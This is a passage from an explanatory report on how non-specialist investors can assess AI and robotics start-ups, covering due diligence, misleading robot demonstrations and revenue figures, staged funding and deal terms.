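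The time that investors and start-ups spent together fell when checking became more costly.

| Change | Difference in meeting hours |
|---|---|
| The sector becomes hotter by one standard deviation (more deals than in the previous two years) | 15% to 34% fewer |
| Twice as many rival investors meet the start-up each month | 13% fewer |
| The venture firm makes twice as many deals per investment professional | 22% fewer |
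| The start-up is twice as far away | 35% fewer |

These comparisons use only the deals with a recorded meeting. The distance result is the least reliable guide to total effort, because investors can replace a flight with a video call. The other results describe conditions common in frontier AI, where several firms may compete for a well-known founder's attention. Californian investors also spent less time in meetings, averaging 17 hours when the phones recorded any meeting, compared with 27 in New York and 37 in Boston.

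Investors cut back on checking most sharply in the boom of 2021. Fu and Taylor quote an account that the hedge fund Tiger Global sometimes offered terms within 48 hours that year. Meeting times rose again in the second half of 2022, after the number of deals had fallen. The researchers can't prove that competition caused investors to do less checking, because hot deals may differ from others in ways the data don't show. Still, the pattern is consistent with investors fearing they would lose companies to faster rivals.

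Investors may also expect somebody else to check the technology. Aran and Packin (2025), in *Due Diligence Dilemma*, argue that venture firms hurry and rely on each other's checks because they want to seem friendly to founders. They wrote after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with many prominent backers. Skipping a review can make sense for each investor even when the group would benefit from one. Suppose five firms each plan to put $20 million into a company, and there is a 2% chance that it has a fatal flaw which a $500,000 technical review would expose. The review would save each firm $400,000 on average, so none of them would pay for it alone, but it would save the group $2 million on average, four times its cost.

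The firms could solve this by sharing the cost of testing, or by asking the lead investor exactly what he tested. They could also test the technology after signing a term sheet, which is mostly non-binding and usually prevents the company from negotiating with other investors for a while. This lets a firm name its price quickly and make the investment conditional on a technical test. But founders talk to each other, and a firm that often withdraws at this point will struggle to win the next popular deal.

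Due diligence can also benefit founders whom the investor turns down. *The broader role of venture capital due diligence* (Yin et al., 2025) examines about 2,000 applicants to a British seed fund that assigned its reviewers at random. Among applicants who got no money, those who went through due diligence grew faster over the next two years but were also more likely to close. The researchers think that founders learned from the process, particularly about website technology. An investor has no reason to consider any such benefit to rejected founders when he decides how much checking to do.

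### What more checking is worth

Fu and Taylor measured how much a company's value rose before its next round for each dollar invested. They found more very good and very bad outcomes when investors had done less due diligence, as measured by time spent in meetings. The difference was modest. When their measure of meeting time was one standard deviation higher, the spread of results was about 125% rather than 130%, though events after the investment add a lot of noise to these figures.

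They explain the pattern with a model in which an investor decides how much money to put into a company whose quality he cannot observe. Checking gives him a clue to the quality. The model predicts how far the return on his last dollar will vary:

variance of the log return on the last dollar = 1 / (ν₀ + τ)

ν₀ is the precision of what he knew at the start, and τ is the precision of what he learns by checking. If both equal 1, the variance is 0.5. If he checks more thoroughly and raises τ to 3, it falls to 0.25.

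An investor who knows little gives some companies too much money and others too little. In the researchers' example, he would invest $4 million if he knew how good a company was. The company's value would rise by $6 million, a gain of $2 million after subtracting his investment. Because he is unsure, he invests only $2 million, the value rises by $3 million, and the gain is $1 million. His ignorance costs $1 million, half of what he invested.

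He would have trouble noticing this loss. In the example, each dollar he invests adds $1.50 to the company's value in both cases, so his record looks the same. In most of the researchers' tests on real deals, meeting time had no significant relationship with average returns. In the rest, more meetings were associated with slightly lower returns. An investor who looked only at his returns could easily conclude that due diligence was a waste of time.

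Fu and Taylor estimate that doubling the hours of due diligence would add value equal to about 6% of the money invested. Under other assumptions, the gain ranges from 2.5% to nearly 20%. On a $3 million deal, 6% is $180,000, or about $1,525 per extra hour if doubling means another 118 hours of work. Their June 2025 revision has the same main conclusions.

The estimate is rough because it relies on a simple model and on correlations that may have other causes. It also covers the gain to all the company's owners. An investor entitled to a fifth of that gain earns about $305 an hour from checking, which may be less than he could earn by looking for another deal. He would then have good reason to stop checking, even if more checking would benefit the owners as a group.

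The balance should be different for the largest AI investments. A thorough test costs very little compared with a $300 million investment, so cost is a weak reason to skip it, although fear of losing the deal may still be a strong one. The phone data don't measure how much a technical test in particular would add, because they count an hour with the engineers the same as an hour with the sales director.

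### What AI tools do in due diligence

Venture firms now use AI for much of the reading they do before a decision. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people at venture firms that use AI heavily, mostly in Europe and North America. The firms use language models to turn pitch decks, recorded calls, financial models and a company's confidential documents into material they can search and compare. They also look for new companies with software that tracks signs such as hiring, website visits, scientific publications and activity on GitHub, where programmers share code.

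These systems strongly influence which founders an investor meets. One firm's software examines about a thousand companies a week and narrows them to a few dozen. At another firm, only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. Some firms let more weak companies through so that the software doesn't reject unusual founders. People still make the final decision, partly because limited partners require it.

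The interviews took place between May and December 2025, so the tools they describe are now at least a year old. The firms were also unusually keen on these tools, and the interviews did not measure whether the tools lead to better investments. Hellmann and colleagues expect that once firms all have similar software, their main advantages over one another will be human conviction, gut feeling and personal networks. That may be right, but the people they interviewed earn their living from those qualities, and a gut feeling can be wrong even if software cannot imitate it.

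An AI model may be most useful to a generalist for finding questions he would not have known to ask. It can explain a paper, list the assumptions behind a research plan, or write test tasks that the company has never seen. It could also compare documents that a busy partner would read weeks apart, such as a pitch deck that promises full automation and a contract with a call centre. But a model that reads only what the founder supplies will repeat her mistakes and lies. A summary of Nate's pitch deck, for example, would have repeated the false claim that the app worked without human intervention.

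Investors who all use similar models also risk losing the independence that made the MIT mentors' opinions valuable. If ten firms give the same documents to the same model and it overlooks the same flaw each time, the company has in effect had one review.

The tools may even leave less time for testing. Hellmann and colleagues found that firms now put more emphasis on speed, and that slower ones miss out on fast-moving deals. Software can cut the reading of a company's documents from a week to an hour, but it can't shorten a month-long customer trial or a three-week training run. If a rival is ready to sign as soon as the reading is finished, an investor who waits for those results may lose the deal.

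## How robotics companies show that their machines work

A generalist investor who can't follow a paper on training methods can still watch a robot load a dishwasher, and will probably feel able to judge what he sees. Robotics founders therefore have a kind of evidence that a new AI laboratory lacks. But a film shows only one result, not who was controlling the robot, how many attempts the team made, or whether the robot could do the same job in a different kitchen.

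### What a film leaves out

A robot that appears to work by itself may be teleoperated, meaning that a person controls it from a distance, often with hand controllers or a virtual-reality headset. Companies have honest reasons to do this, because recordings of a person's movements are useful for training. The Chinese company RealMan, for example, puts robots in real workplaces and has people operate them remotely to collect data, as 叶 reported in *机器人商业订单被指虚假繁荣 业内人士怎么看？* (2026) for the newspaper *National Business Daily*. A visitor could watch one of these robots do its job and wrongly conclude that it was autonomous.

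The team may also have prepared the scene. Many Chinese robot makers get training data from centres built to look like homes, shops and factories. *估值泡沫还是真实需求？* (李, 田 and 李, 2026), an investigation for the *STAR Market Daily*, reports that the lighting, the floor and the positions of objects hardly change in these centres. It also describes a common complaint that robots do well in the laboratory and fail in real surroundings. A company can avoid that problem by filming its robot in the room where it was trained.

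"It's really easy for people to pull a demo together," Andrei Danescu told Lichtenberg (2026) in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*. Danescu runs Dexory, which makes robots that scan warehouse shelves. He thinks investors should look for machines that have worked at a hundred sites for a year or two. He has an interest in saying so, since Dexory already has robots at customers' sites, but a long deployment tests many things that a film can't.

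### Why long tasks fail

Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and a robot that is good at each step can still be bad at the job. Suppose a robot has to complete ten steps to clear a table, and it succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, it finishes the whole task

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60% of the time. With twenty steps it finishes only 36% of the time. To finish ten steps 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time, which means cutting its failures per step to a tenth.

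An investor who sees a film of only one step of a task will overrate the robot. An investor who watches the whole task once may also overrate it, since the team may have filmed several takes.

Robots can succeed more often than calculated above if they detect their mistakes. A robot that can try each failed step a second time, with the same chance of success, finishes all ten steps 97.5% of the time. But some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. If the robot can retry only half of its failed steps, it finishes about 77% of the time. An investor can easily test whether a robot recovers from mistakes by moving an object while the robot is reaching for it.

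The failures may not be independent either. If most of them happen because bright sunlight interferes with the camera, the robot will finish more than 60% of its tasks overall but very few in a sunny room, so a customer with large windows can't rely on the average.

### From a demonstration to evidence

An investor can turn a demonstration into a useful test by asking for six measurements.

| What to measure | Why a film can mislead |
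|---|---|
| Successes out of all attempts | The team chooses which attempt to publish |
| Human interventions per hour | Somebody off camera may control the robot or put objects back in place |
| Success with new objects and in new rooms | The robot may have practised with the same cup on the same table |
| Tasks completed per hour | An editor can speed up the film or cut out the pauses |
| Running time between faults | A two-minute film ends before parts overheat or wear out |
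| Cost per completed task | The film shows neither the price of the robot nor the wages of its helpers |

Interventions matter because they limit how much labour the robot saves. If a robot needs help six times an hour and each problem takes two minutes to fix, it takes up 12 minutes of a person's time every hour. One person can then look after at most five robots, and fewer in practice because some will need help at the same time. If a robot needs one operator all the time, the company still needs a worker for each robot, although she works in a different place.

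Most of these measurements require more patience than technical training. An investor can spend a day at a customer's site with a stopwatch, bring objects from a nearby shop, and write down every time somebody touches the robot or its controls. The investor will still need an engineer to say whether a fault is easy to fix.

### Trials that companies publish

Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds, and that it also cut the time to process a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. If the attempts were independent, a robot with a true failure rate above about 1 in 760 would have less than a 5% chance of completing that many tasks without an error. This is good evidence that the robot is reliable, but only for this kind of work over one shift.

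A total can sound more impressive than the rate behind it. A sponsored headline on the trade site *The Robot Report* said that six robots made by AgiBot, a Chinese company, had completed 1,730 tasks in 24 hours at a Shanghai convenience store. That is 12 tasks per robot per hour, or one every five minutes. An investor can't tell whether that rate is fast without knowing what counted as a task and how long a shop assistant would need.

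Investors should be especially careful about inferring general ability from a narrow success. AI-powered robots still struggle with many simple tasks, from untangling cables to chopping vegetables, according to The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*. A company that says its model can control a robot in any home should therefore let someone else choose the homes and tasks for the test. It should also publish each result separately, because an average over fifty tasks could hide the fact that the robot does thirty perfectly and cannot do the other twenty.

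### What is known about Digit

Agility Robotics has probably published more about its commercial work than any other American maker of humanoid robots, because it had to disclose its accounts to list its shares. It joined the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026 by merging with a SPAC, a listed company that exists only to buy a private one. Rivals such as Figure and Apptronik are still private and have not disclosed their accounts (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility's robot, Digit, mostly carries totes, the plastic boxes that warehouses use.

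The best evidence for Digit comes from the logistics company GXO, which says that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at its warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. A customer's statement is more credible than a film made by the seller. But Nexithon Technologies notes that neither GXO nor Agility has said how many robots did the work or how long they took. Agility's slides from October do list three robots at GXO.

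Each robot's hourly rate depends heavily on those missing figures. If the work took two years of 250 working days each, one robot working a single eight-hour shift a day would have moved 25 totes an hour. Three robots working two eight-hour shifts a day would have moved about four an hour each.

Agility also reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". If this means that 98 totes out of 100 arrive where they should, a robot that moves 500 a day leaves ten for someone to fix. The measure seems to leave out time when the robot isn't working, so a robot that was broken all afternoon could still score 98%. Agility has not published how often its robots are available for work or what share of tasks need a person's help.

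Agility says its robots have run for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. An investor can compare this with its revenue. Under its "robots-as-a-service" plan for the next version of Digit, Agility will keep ownership of the robots and charge about $8,500 a month for each. Sankar (2026), a venture investor who analyzed the listing documents in *Agility Robotics*, found that services revenue, which included rental income, was $244,375 in 2024 and $213,349 in 2025. Agility's entire revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362. At $8,500 a month, these three sums would pay for about 74 months of one robot's work, which is only about 25,000 hours even at two shifts a day.

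The other hours may come from earlier years, from robots that customers bought outright, or from trials that Agility gave away or sold cheaply. None of this is improper, but the gap suggests that customers did not pay the planned price for all 65,000 hours.

Whether customers will pay that price depends on how many totes Digit moves for it. Sankar calculates that Digit costs about $49 an hour if it works one shift a day, five days a week. A warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, including either taxes and benefits or an agency's fee, so the robot has to work about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day, to cost the same per hour.

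Beer (2026) explains in *AI Is Getting a Body* that a robot with the same hourly cost as a person must also work as fast to be as economical. Suppose a worker who costs $26 an hour moves 120 totes in that time, while a robot at the same hourly cost moves 60. Each tote costs 22 cents with the worker and 43 cents with the robot. If the robot also needs ten minutes of a worker's help every hour, its cost rises to 51 cents per tote. Both speeds are invented, because Agility hasn't published the speed of its Digit robot.

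GXO plans to use Digit at two more warehouses from early 2027, which suggests that the first trial went well enough to continue. But its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one to be a couple of years away. GXO has also signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 robots from Apptronik, so it hasn't settled on Digit.

### How orders and revenue can mislead

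Generalist investors can read an income statement more easily than a robot's test records, and orders and revenue look like the strongest evidence a young company can offer. To judge that evidence, they still have to ask who the customers are and why they bought.

In 2025, Agility had $1.78 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million. About $1.13 million of the sales, or 64%, came from related parties, meaning people or companies with another tie to the seller, such as owning its shares. Sankar traced nearly all of this to one unnamed investor who ordered five robots for $1.05 million. The order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated buyer, because the investor owned part of Agility and could gain if its sales made the company look more valuable. He may also have needed the robots.

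Agility has also announced more than $300 million of orders for Digit's fifth version, all from one three-year contract for 1,000 robots with a single customer, again a related party. The contract depends on Agility meeting milestones and specifications, and the company says in its filings that the total "is not a measure of current period revenue", as GeekWire reported. By late November Agility had built about ten of these robots.

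The customer will also receive warrants, which are rights to buy Agility's shares, as the robots go into service. In effect, Agility is giving the customer a discount in the form of shares. Under its accounting policy, Agility subtracts the value of the warrants from the revenue it reports, so each robot will bring in less than its monthly fee. An outsider who sees only the announced total will overestimate both the number of customers and the price they are willing to pay.

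Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, reports that some of the SPAC's shareholders took their money back, so its own fund supplied about $164 million to the listing instead of the roughly $420 million the companies had expected. Investors in SPACs often withdraw whatever the merger partner is like, so the withdrawals are weaker evidence about Digit than they may seem. Those who stayed valued Agility at about $2.5 billion, some 1,400 times its 2025 sales.

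Even genuine revenue from unconnected customers may not show that robots can replace workers. The Chinese company Unitree is profitable and listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026. But in the first three quarters of 2025, 73.6% of its humanoid revenue came from research and education and only 9% from industry, according to *数采商眼里的具身智能*, an investigation for the business magazine *Caijing* (黄, 2026). Universities buy humanoids to experiment with, so their orders show that Unitree builds good hardware at an acceptable price, but not that its robots can already do the work a factory needs.

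Sales figures are also limited evidence that robots can do useful work. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, has estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were doing practical work. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

### The dispute over data-collection centres in China

In September 2026, a public argument began in China over whether some robot makers were creating their own demand. The argument concerned centres where people operate robots to produce training data. 李 and colleagues count 106 such centres, of which 84 were operating by August without a stable way to make money.

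In a typical arrangement, a company owned by the local government pays for the centre and buys the robots, and the robot maker records the sale as revenue. The centre's staff then operate the robots, and the maker buys the data they produce. The reported revenue can mislead an investor. In a hypothetical case, a maker sells 100 robots for 150,000 yuan each and reports 15 million yuan of sales. If it then pays the centre 12 million yuan for data, it has received only 3 million yuan overall.

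Whether the sale was genuine depends mostly on the data's value to the maker. If the maker needed the data and would have paid 12 million yuan for them elsewhere, it has made two ordinary transactions with the same partner. If the data are useless, it has given the centre a hidden 80% discount.

Shao Tianlan, the founder of Mech-Mind, started the argument with a WeChat post on 9 September. Mech-Mind makes vision systems and other components for industrial robots. Shao wrote that some well-known companies were using data-collection centres, leasing companies and deals with connected parties to produce false and unsustainable revenue so they could list their shares quickly. Yicai Global's *Mech-Mind’s Founder Calls Out Galbot in Comments Under His Post* (2026) reported that he named Galbot, a Beijing company preparing to list, in a comment the next day. He did not say which of Galbot's sales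 he meant, according to 第一财经's *创业公司称机器人赛道资本化，质疑“攒局型”创业、收入有水分* (2026).

Galbot answered the same day that it would not take part in a war of words. It said its robots were already at work in industry, shops and pharmacies, and that two years of regular operation had proved them. On 12 September it said that online rumours about the company were false and that it had reported them to the police. *两条朋友圈扯下具身智能遮羞布* (龚, 2026) criticises Galbot for publishing no audited figures and for not directly answering the point about connected parties.

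龚 also suggests that Shao may have wanted to blame other companies' conduct for the fall in Mech-Mind's shares, which had dropped by as much as 26% after it listed in Hong Kong on 1 September. Galbot was one of Mech-Mind's customers, which could have given Shao inside knowledge or a private grievance. Shao gave no details and Galbot gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge the accusation.

AgiBot also had financial ties to some of its customers. In July 2025 it won a contract worth about 12.7 million yuan to supply robots for a centre in Zhuhai. AgiBot owned 30% of the buyer, and a local holding company that owned another 40% was also a shareholder in AgiBot, according to 互联网江湖's *当机器人开始说“真话”，智元们调整叙述逻辑* (2026), which cites *Caijing*. In September 2025 AgiBot provisionally won an order worth about 31 million yuan from a centre in Hubei, and four months later it agreed to buy thousands of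 hours of training data from the same centre. The contracts and deliveries were real, but the buyers were not independent of AgiBot. AgiBot may still have had a use for the data.

黄 reports a more serious case, in which a data supplier, speaking under a pseudonym, said he had signed contracts worth several million yuan with a robot company. One side bought hardware and the other bought data, but he said neither delivered anything. He also said that several robot companies hoping to go public had asked him for similar help. He named no company, but if his account is true, the sales were fictitious, unlike those under an ordinary data-collection contract.

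Other founders disagree about which of these orders are fake. Jin Ge, who runs the robot maker Lingyu, told 李 and colleagues that nearly all the centres use the buy-back arrangement. He compared it to a food company agreeing in advance to buy a farmer's crop, and said it becomes fake only when a maker pays high prices for data it can't use. About half of Lingyu's robots had gone to such centres. Jiang Zheyuan, the founder of Noetix, considers any order fake if the buyer insists that the maker buy back the data. He said none of his company's orders in 2026 came from data collection.

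Jin's test is fairer in principle, but Jiang's is easier for an outsider to apply, because reading a contract doesn't require knowing what the data are worth. Even the people who run the centres may struggle to value the data. RealMan left a training centre in Beijing in 2026, and the company leading the project told reporters that RealMan's data had not been good enough and that it couldn't verify RealMan's claim to have sold some. RealMan said the centre had produced a large amount of data but was still essentially a laboratory, and that useful data had to come from real workplaces.

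Even honest sales can also be a poor guide to future revenue. Jin himself admitted that revenue would collapse at companies that depend on these orders if local governments cut their budgets. According to a report by The Information, cited in 鞭牛士's *机器人行业爆发口水战* (2026), China's securities regulator has informally told banks that humanoid robot makers need sustainable revenue, shrinking losses or real technical innovation to go public.

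Tang Jincao, the chairman of the investment firm Shuimu Capital, described checks that need no knowledge of robotics. He suggests finding out how often the robots are switched on, how much electricity they use and what their maintenance records contain. A robot that has used no electricity since it arrived is probably not working, even if there is a contract for its use. He also suggests tracing who paid, whether a leasing or trading company stood in between, and whether the customer has links to the shareholders. Tang worries most when sales grow very quickly, the customers are close to the investors, the robots are mostly idle and the maker buys most of the data itself.

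### How much a professor's name is worth

A founder's academic standing should matter less in robotics than in AI software once a company has machines at customers' sites, because investors then have better evidence. Tang's checks, for example, cover robots, payments and customers, not the founders' publications. The finding that experts predict the success of hardware ventures better than that of software ventures is consistent with this. But nobody seems to have directly compared how much investors pay for a professor's reputation in the two fields.

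Before a robotics company has a machine to show, its team's academic standing may matter as much to investors as it does in AI software. At that stage they are judging a research plan, as they would be with a new AI laboratory. Embo, for example, emphasised its team's research projects when it announced its seed round.

Agility has passed through both stages. It grew out of a robotics laboratory at Oregon State University in 2015, and one of its founders, Jonathan Hurst, still speaks for it at industry events. But since March 2024 its chief executive has been Peggy Johnson, who previously worked at Microsoft, Qualcomm and Magic Leap, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility's plan now depends on cutting the cost of each Digit's parts from about $150,000 to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year, and to $30,000 when it builds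 10,000. A strong research record on walking robots is weak evidence that a company can cut costs this way. Experience of running a factory would be more relevant, and the manufacturer Foxconn led a $201 million investment in Agility as part of its Nasdaq listing.

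## Paying in stages and spreading the risk

Investors can learn from a customer trial whether a robot works today, but they can't check in advance whether an untested research plan will succeed. They can instead fund a first experiment and see the result before deciding whether to fund the rest.

### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose an investor owns all of a company that needs $100 million to finish a project. The project has a 10% chance of being worth $800 million and is otherwise worthless. If the investor pays the $100 million all at once, he gets back $80 million on average, so he loses $20 million.

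Now suppose the first $10 million pays for a test that shows whether the project will work. Nine times out of ten the result is bad, and he stops after losing $10 million. One time in ten he pays the other $90 million and receives $800 million. His average gain is

0.1 × ($800 million − $90 million) − $10 million = $61 million.

The technology and its total cost are unchanged. The investor does $81 million better on average because, in nine cases out of ten, he no longer pays the last $90 million.

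Real tests are sometimes wrong. If every sound project passes but half of the doomed ones pass too, only 18% of the projects that pass will succeed, though the investor still gains about $20 million on average. If more than three quarters of the doomed projects pass, he would do better not to invest at all. A generalist should choose a test whose result he can understand and that the founder can't rig, since a doomed project will nearly always pass a rigged test.

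Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, use a similar example to argue that start-ups are best understood as experiments. In their example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose one project in ten would pass an early test, and those that pass have a 10% chance of success. An investor should be willing to pay up to $89 for that test, even though nine out of ten projects that pass it will still fail.

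Investors need such tests because they are poor at predicting returns when they first invest. At one successful firm that Kerr and colleagues studied, the correlation between the scores partners gave investments at that point and the eventual returns was only 0.1.

Investors seem to monitor companies more often when the risk of loss is greater. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored companies more frequently in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending. If the research fails, there may be nothing to sell, whereas a failed factory still has its machines.

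The right to stop funding a company is useful only if the investor is willing to use it. Kerr and colleagues note that venture firms often bring in a new investor for each round, so that someone with no past decision to defend examines the company. But they add that a firm may keep funding a weak company to build a reputation for being friendly to founders. That temptation is probably strong in frontier AI, where a firm that abandons one well-known researcher may worry that the next one will go elsewhere.

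### Many small bets

Stages also let a fund try more companies. A fund with $400 million could pay the full $100 million for four of the projects in the first example, and would have a 34% chance of backing at least one success. If it instead paid for twenty tests at $10 million each, that chance would rise to 88%, and it could keep $180 million to finish two winners.

That figure assumes the companies succeed or fail independently. But all twenty might rely on the same assumption about how AI will develop. If the assumption is right, each has an independent 20% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. With even odds on the assumption, each company still has a 10% chance, but the fund's chance of at least one success falls to 49%. A fund that owns twenty AI companies may therefore be less diversified than its number of companies suggests.

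*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) studies what investors did when startups' first experiments suddenly became cheaper. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power and storage, so a new internet company could find out whether anybody wanted its product without first buying servers. The paper compares industries that benefited, such as software and online retail, with industries that didn't, such as drugs and semiconductors, using a sample of 8,961 companies that raised a first round between 2002 and 2010.

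First rounds in the industries that benefited became about 20% smaller relative to those in other industries. The number of companies getting a first investment there rose from about 375 a year to more than 700, compared with a rise from 350 to 450 elsewhere. Investors also became 14% to 21% less likely to take a board seat in the first round, and they abandoned more companies afterwards. Critics and some investors call this approach "spray and pray".

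A simple formula explains the change. If the first stage costs X, the second costs Y, and a company that passes the first stage has a chance p of ending up worth V, the lowest chance of passing that an investor should accept is

X / (p × V − Y).

In the researchers' example, the first stage costs $4 million, the second costs $10 million, and a company that passes the first stage has a 40% chance of being worth $100 million. The investor needs the company to have at least a 13.3% chance of passing to break even. If the first stage costs $2 million, he needs only 6.7%, so he can back long shots he would previously have refused.

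The evidence suggests that investors were backing long shots rather than simply lowering their standards. A long shot that passes a hard test should rise more in value than a company that everybody expected to pass. In the industries that benefited, companies that raised a second round rose in value by 15% to 20% more between rounds than comparable companies elsewhere, although more companies failed.

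The founders who got these investments were younger than earlier founders and had less experience starting companies, so they probably needed more supervision, but they got less. Start-up programmes such as Y Combinator filled some of the gap by training many founders at once. Y Combinator typically pays $125,000 for 7% of a company and invests another $375,000 that converts into shares on the best terms the company gives later investors, according to StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Is Thisclose to Finalizing a New Raise at an $850B Valuation*.

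### When the first experiment is expensive

Yann LeCun's company AMI raised a $1.03 billion seed round when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The same money could fund about 2,000 investments of Y Combinator's size. The press uses "neolabs" for new AI companies like AMI that raise large sums for research before they have a product.

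The right to stop is worth less as the first informative test gets more expensive. The table scales the first example up to a project that costs $1 billion in total and has a 10% chance of being worth $8 billion, again with a perfectly accurate test.

| Money spent before the result is known | Average gain or loss | Lowest chance of success worth funding |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | +$610 million | 1.4% |
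| $400 million | +$340 million | 5.4% |
| $800 million | −$20 million | 10.3% |
| $1 billion | −$200 million | 12.5% |

A $400 million test is still worth funding on these numbers, but few funds can afford many of them. A $2 billion fund could pay for five and would have nothing left to finance a company that succeeded. Several firms can share the cost, which limits what each can lose. But sharing doesn't restore their ability to stop funding early, because the company will still spend the $400 million before anyone learns the result.

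Founders can sometimes avoid the problem by training a series of small models and predicting how the next one will perform. An investor could then pay for the small models first. This doesn't help if the founders believe that their method works only at a very large scale. An investor without technical training may be unable to tell whether that belief is sound or merely convenient.

From Gompers's evidence, we might expect investors to watch neolabs closely and pay them in small amounts, because neolabs have few assets to sell and spend nearly everything on research. But there are some good reasons for a large first payment. A laboratory with $1 billion can reserve chips for two years and promise researchers that their jobs will last. In *Flexibility Versus Agency*, Roth (2018) models the choice and finds that money up front can make a project cheaper to run, but also makes conflicts between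 founder and investor more costly and gives up the value of waiting.

A large first round also protects a company against financing risk, the danger that a sound project will need money in a year when nobody is investing. Kerr and colleagues note that this risk is worst for experimental technologies that must raise money many times. Founders of such companies would reasonably prefer one large round to several small ones. An investor who agrees reduces the financing risk but can no longer stop after the first bad result.

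Even when a neolab raises money in several rounds, the next round may not depend on a test. *当估值变成招聘工具* (Leonis Capital, 2026), a venture firm's study of 119 neolabs, compares them with biotechnology companies, which investors revalue after each phase of clinical trials. Outsiders see only scattered signs of a neolab's progress, and strong demand for shares in one round can become a reason to raise the price in the next. An investor who pays in stages on that basis learns whether other investors still want shares.

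A biotechnology company that raises a drug's chance of success from 0.1% to 5% can also sell the drug to a large drug maker, Kerr and colleagues explain, because the buyer can verify the science and a patent protects it. An AI laboratory that disclosed a promising training method to prove its worth might give the method away. But according to Leonis Capital, an AI laboratory that makes a real breakthrough can have paying customers within months, whereas companies in most research-heavy industries take years.

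### Tranches and announced money

An investor can split an investment into tranches under a single contract, with each tranche payable only on a set date or when the company meets an agreed goal. For example, the investor might pay $50 million now and promise another $150 million if the company's model solves 80% of a group of tasks it has not seen before within a year.

Goals that release the next payment are hard to write for frontier AI. A public model may pass the target before the start-up does, so meeting it no longer proves much. The founders may discover a better direction but keep working towards the old goal because their money depends on it. The contract must also name who decides whether the company has met the goal, and a generalist investor should want an independent tester to do this.

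Founders also have a reason to resist tranches. If the contract prices the second tranche at a valuation of $500 million, and the company has succeeded and is worth $2 billion by the time it is paid, the investor gets the new shares at a quarter of their value. A founder with several offers will probably prefer to raise a separate round at a new price.

In recent AI deals, "tranche" often has another meaning, a part of a funding round sold at a different price from the rest. Starcloud, which plans to build data centres in space, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. According to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, the venture firm Benchmark alone led a first tranche at a $250 million valuation, and the second closed days later at more than four times the price. In Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step*, a deal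 lawyer compares such arrangements to selling the same house twice in an afternoon.

Starcloud's valuation quadrupled within a few days, which is too short a time for the company to have completed an experiment that justified the increase. Benchmark got a discount, perhaps because founders will accept a lower price to have its name, and Starcloud got a higher valuation to announce. An outsider who took $1.1 billion as Benchmark's estimate of the company's worth would greatly overestimate the price Benchmark paid for its first shares. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* reported that Gimlet Labs' $300 million round, at a valuation of about $3 billion, also had three tranches. An outsider can't tell from the number of tranches alone whether Gimlet had to meet any goals.

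Announced totals can also overstate how much money a company has. Suppose a neolab announces $1 billion, made up of $250 million in cash, $250 million of computing from a supplier over two years, and $500 million that investors will pay if the first model meets a target. The company can spend only a quarter of that now, and it may never receive half. A rival that announced $600 million and received it all in cash has more to spend today.

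A generalist who knows no machine learning can sort this out by asking for the bank balance, the conditions on money not yet paid, and the price the supplier has put on its computing. The generalist should also ask what happens if the company misses a goal, because investors may be free to pay anyway, walk away or demand a lower price.

### Preferred shares and control

Venture investors usually buy convertible preferred shares. If the company does badly, the investors get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If it does well, they can convert their shares to ordinary ones and take their percentage of the proceeds. Suppose an investor pays $200 million for 20% of a company that has no debts and no other preferred shares.

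| Sale price of the company | Paid to ordinary shares with a 20% stake | Paid to preferred shares with a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| $300 million | $60 million | $200 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| $3 billion | $600 million | $600 million |

The investor put in $200 million at a price that valued the whole company at $1 billion, yet he gets all his money back if the company sells for only $200 million. Part of his investment therefore paid for that protection. The $1 billion valuation overstates what the company is worth because it treats every share as equally valuable.

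The protection gets weaker as more investors buy preferred shares. Suppose they have put in a total of $1.2 billion and the company sells for $600 million. If their claims rank equally, they each recover half their money, but if later investors are paid first, the earliest may get nothing. Investors also cannot use a contract to recover money the company has already spent on a failed training run.

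Control rights let investors act before the money is gone. These rights may include board seats, a veto over a sale or a large expense, or the power to replace the chief executive. Kaplan and Strömberg (2002) found that investors got more control and stronger claims on the proceeds in riskier companies.

Thinking Machines Lab doesn't fit that pattern. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company, which raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had a product. Its voting structure leaves her firmly in charge, according to Future Nexus' *AI's Pre-Product Gold Rush* (2025), which also reports the fundraising. Her investors may have lost little by giving up the power to dismiss her. If they were mainly paying for Murati and the people who wanted to work with her, dismissing her could have destroyed what they had bought. But they also lost much of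 their power to change the company's direction if the research went badly.

### When a large company hires the team

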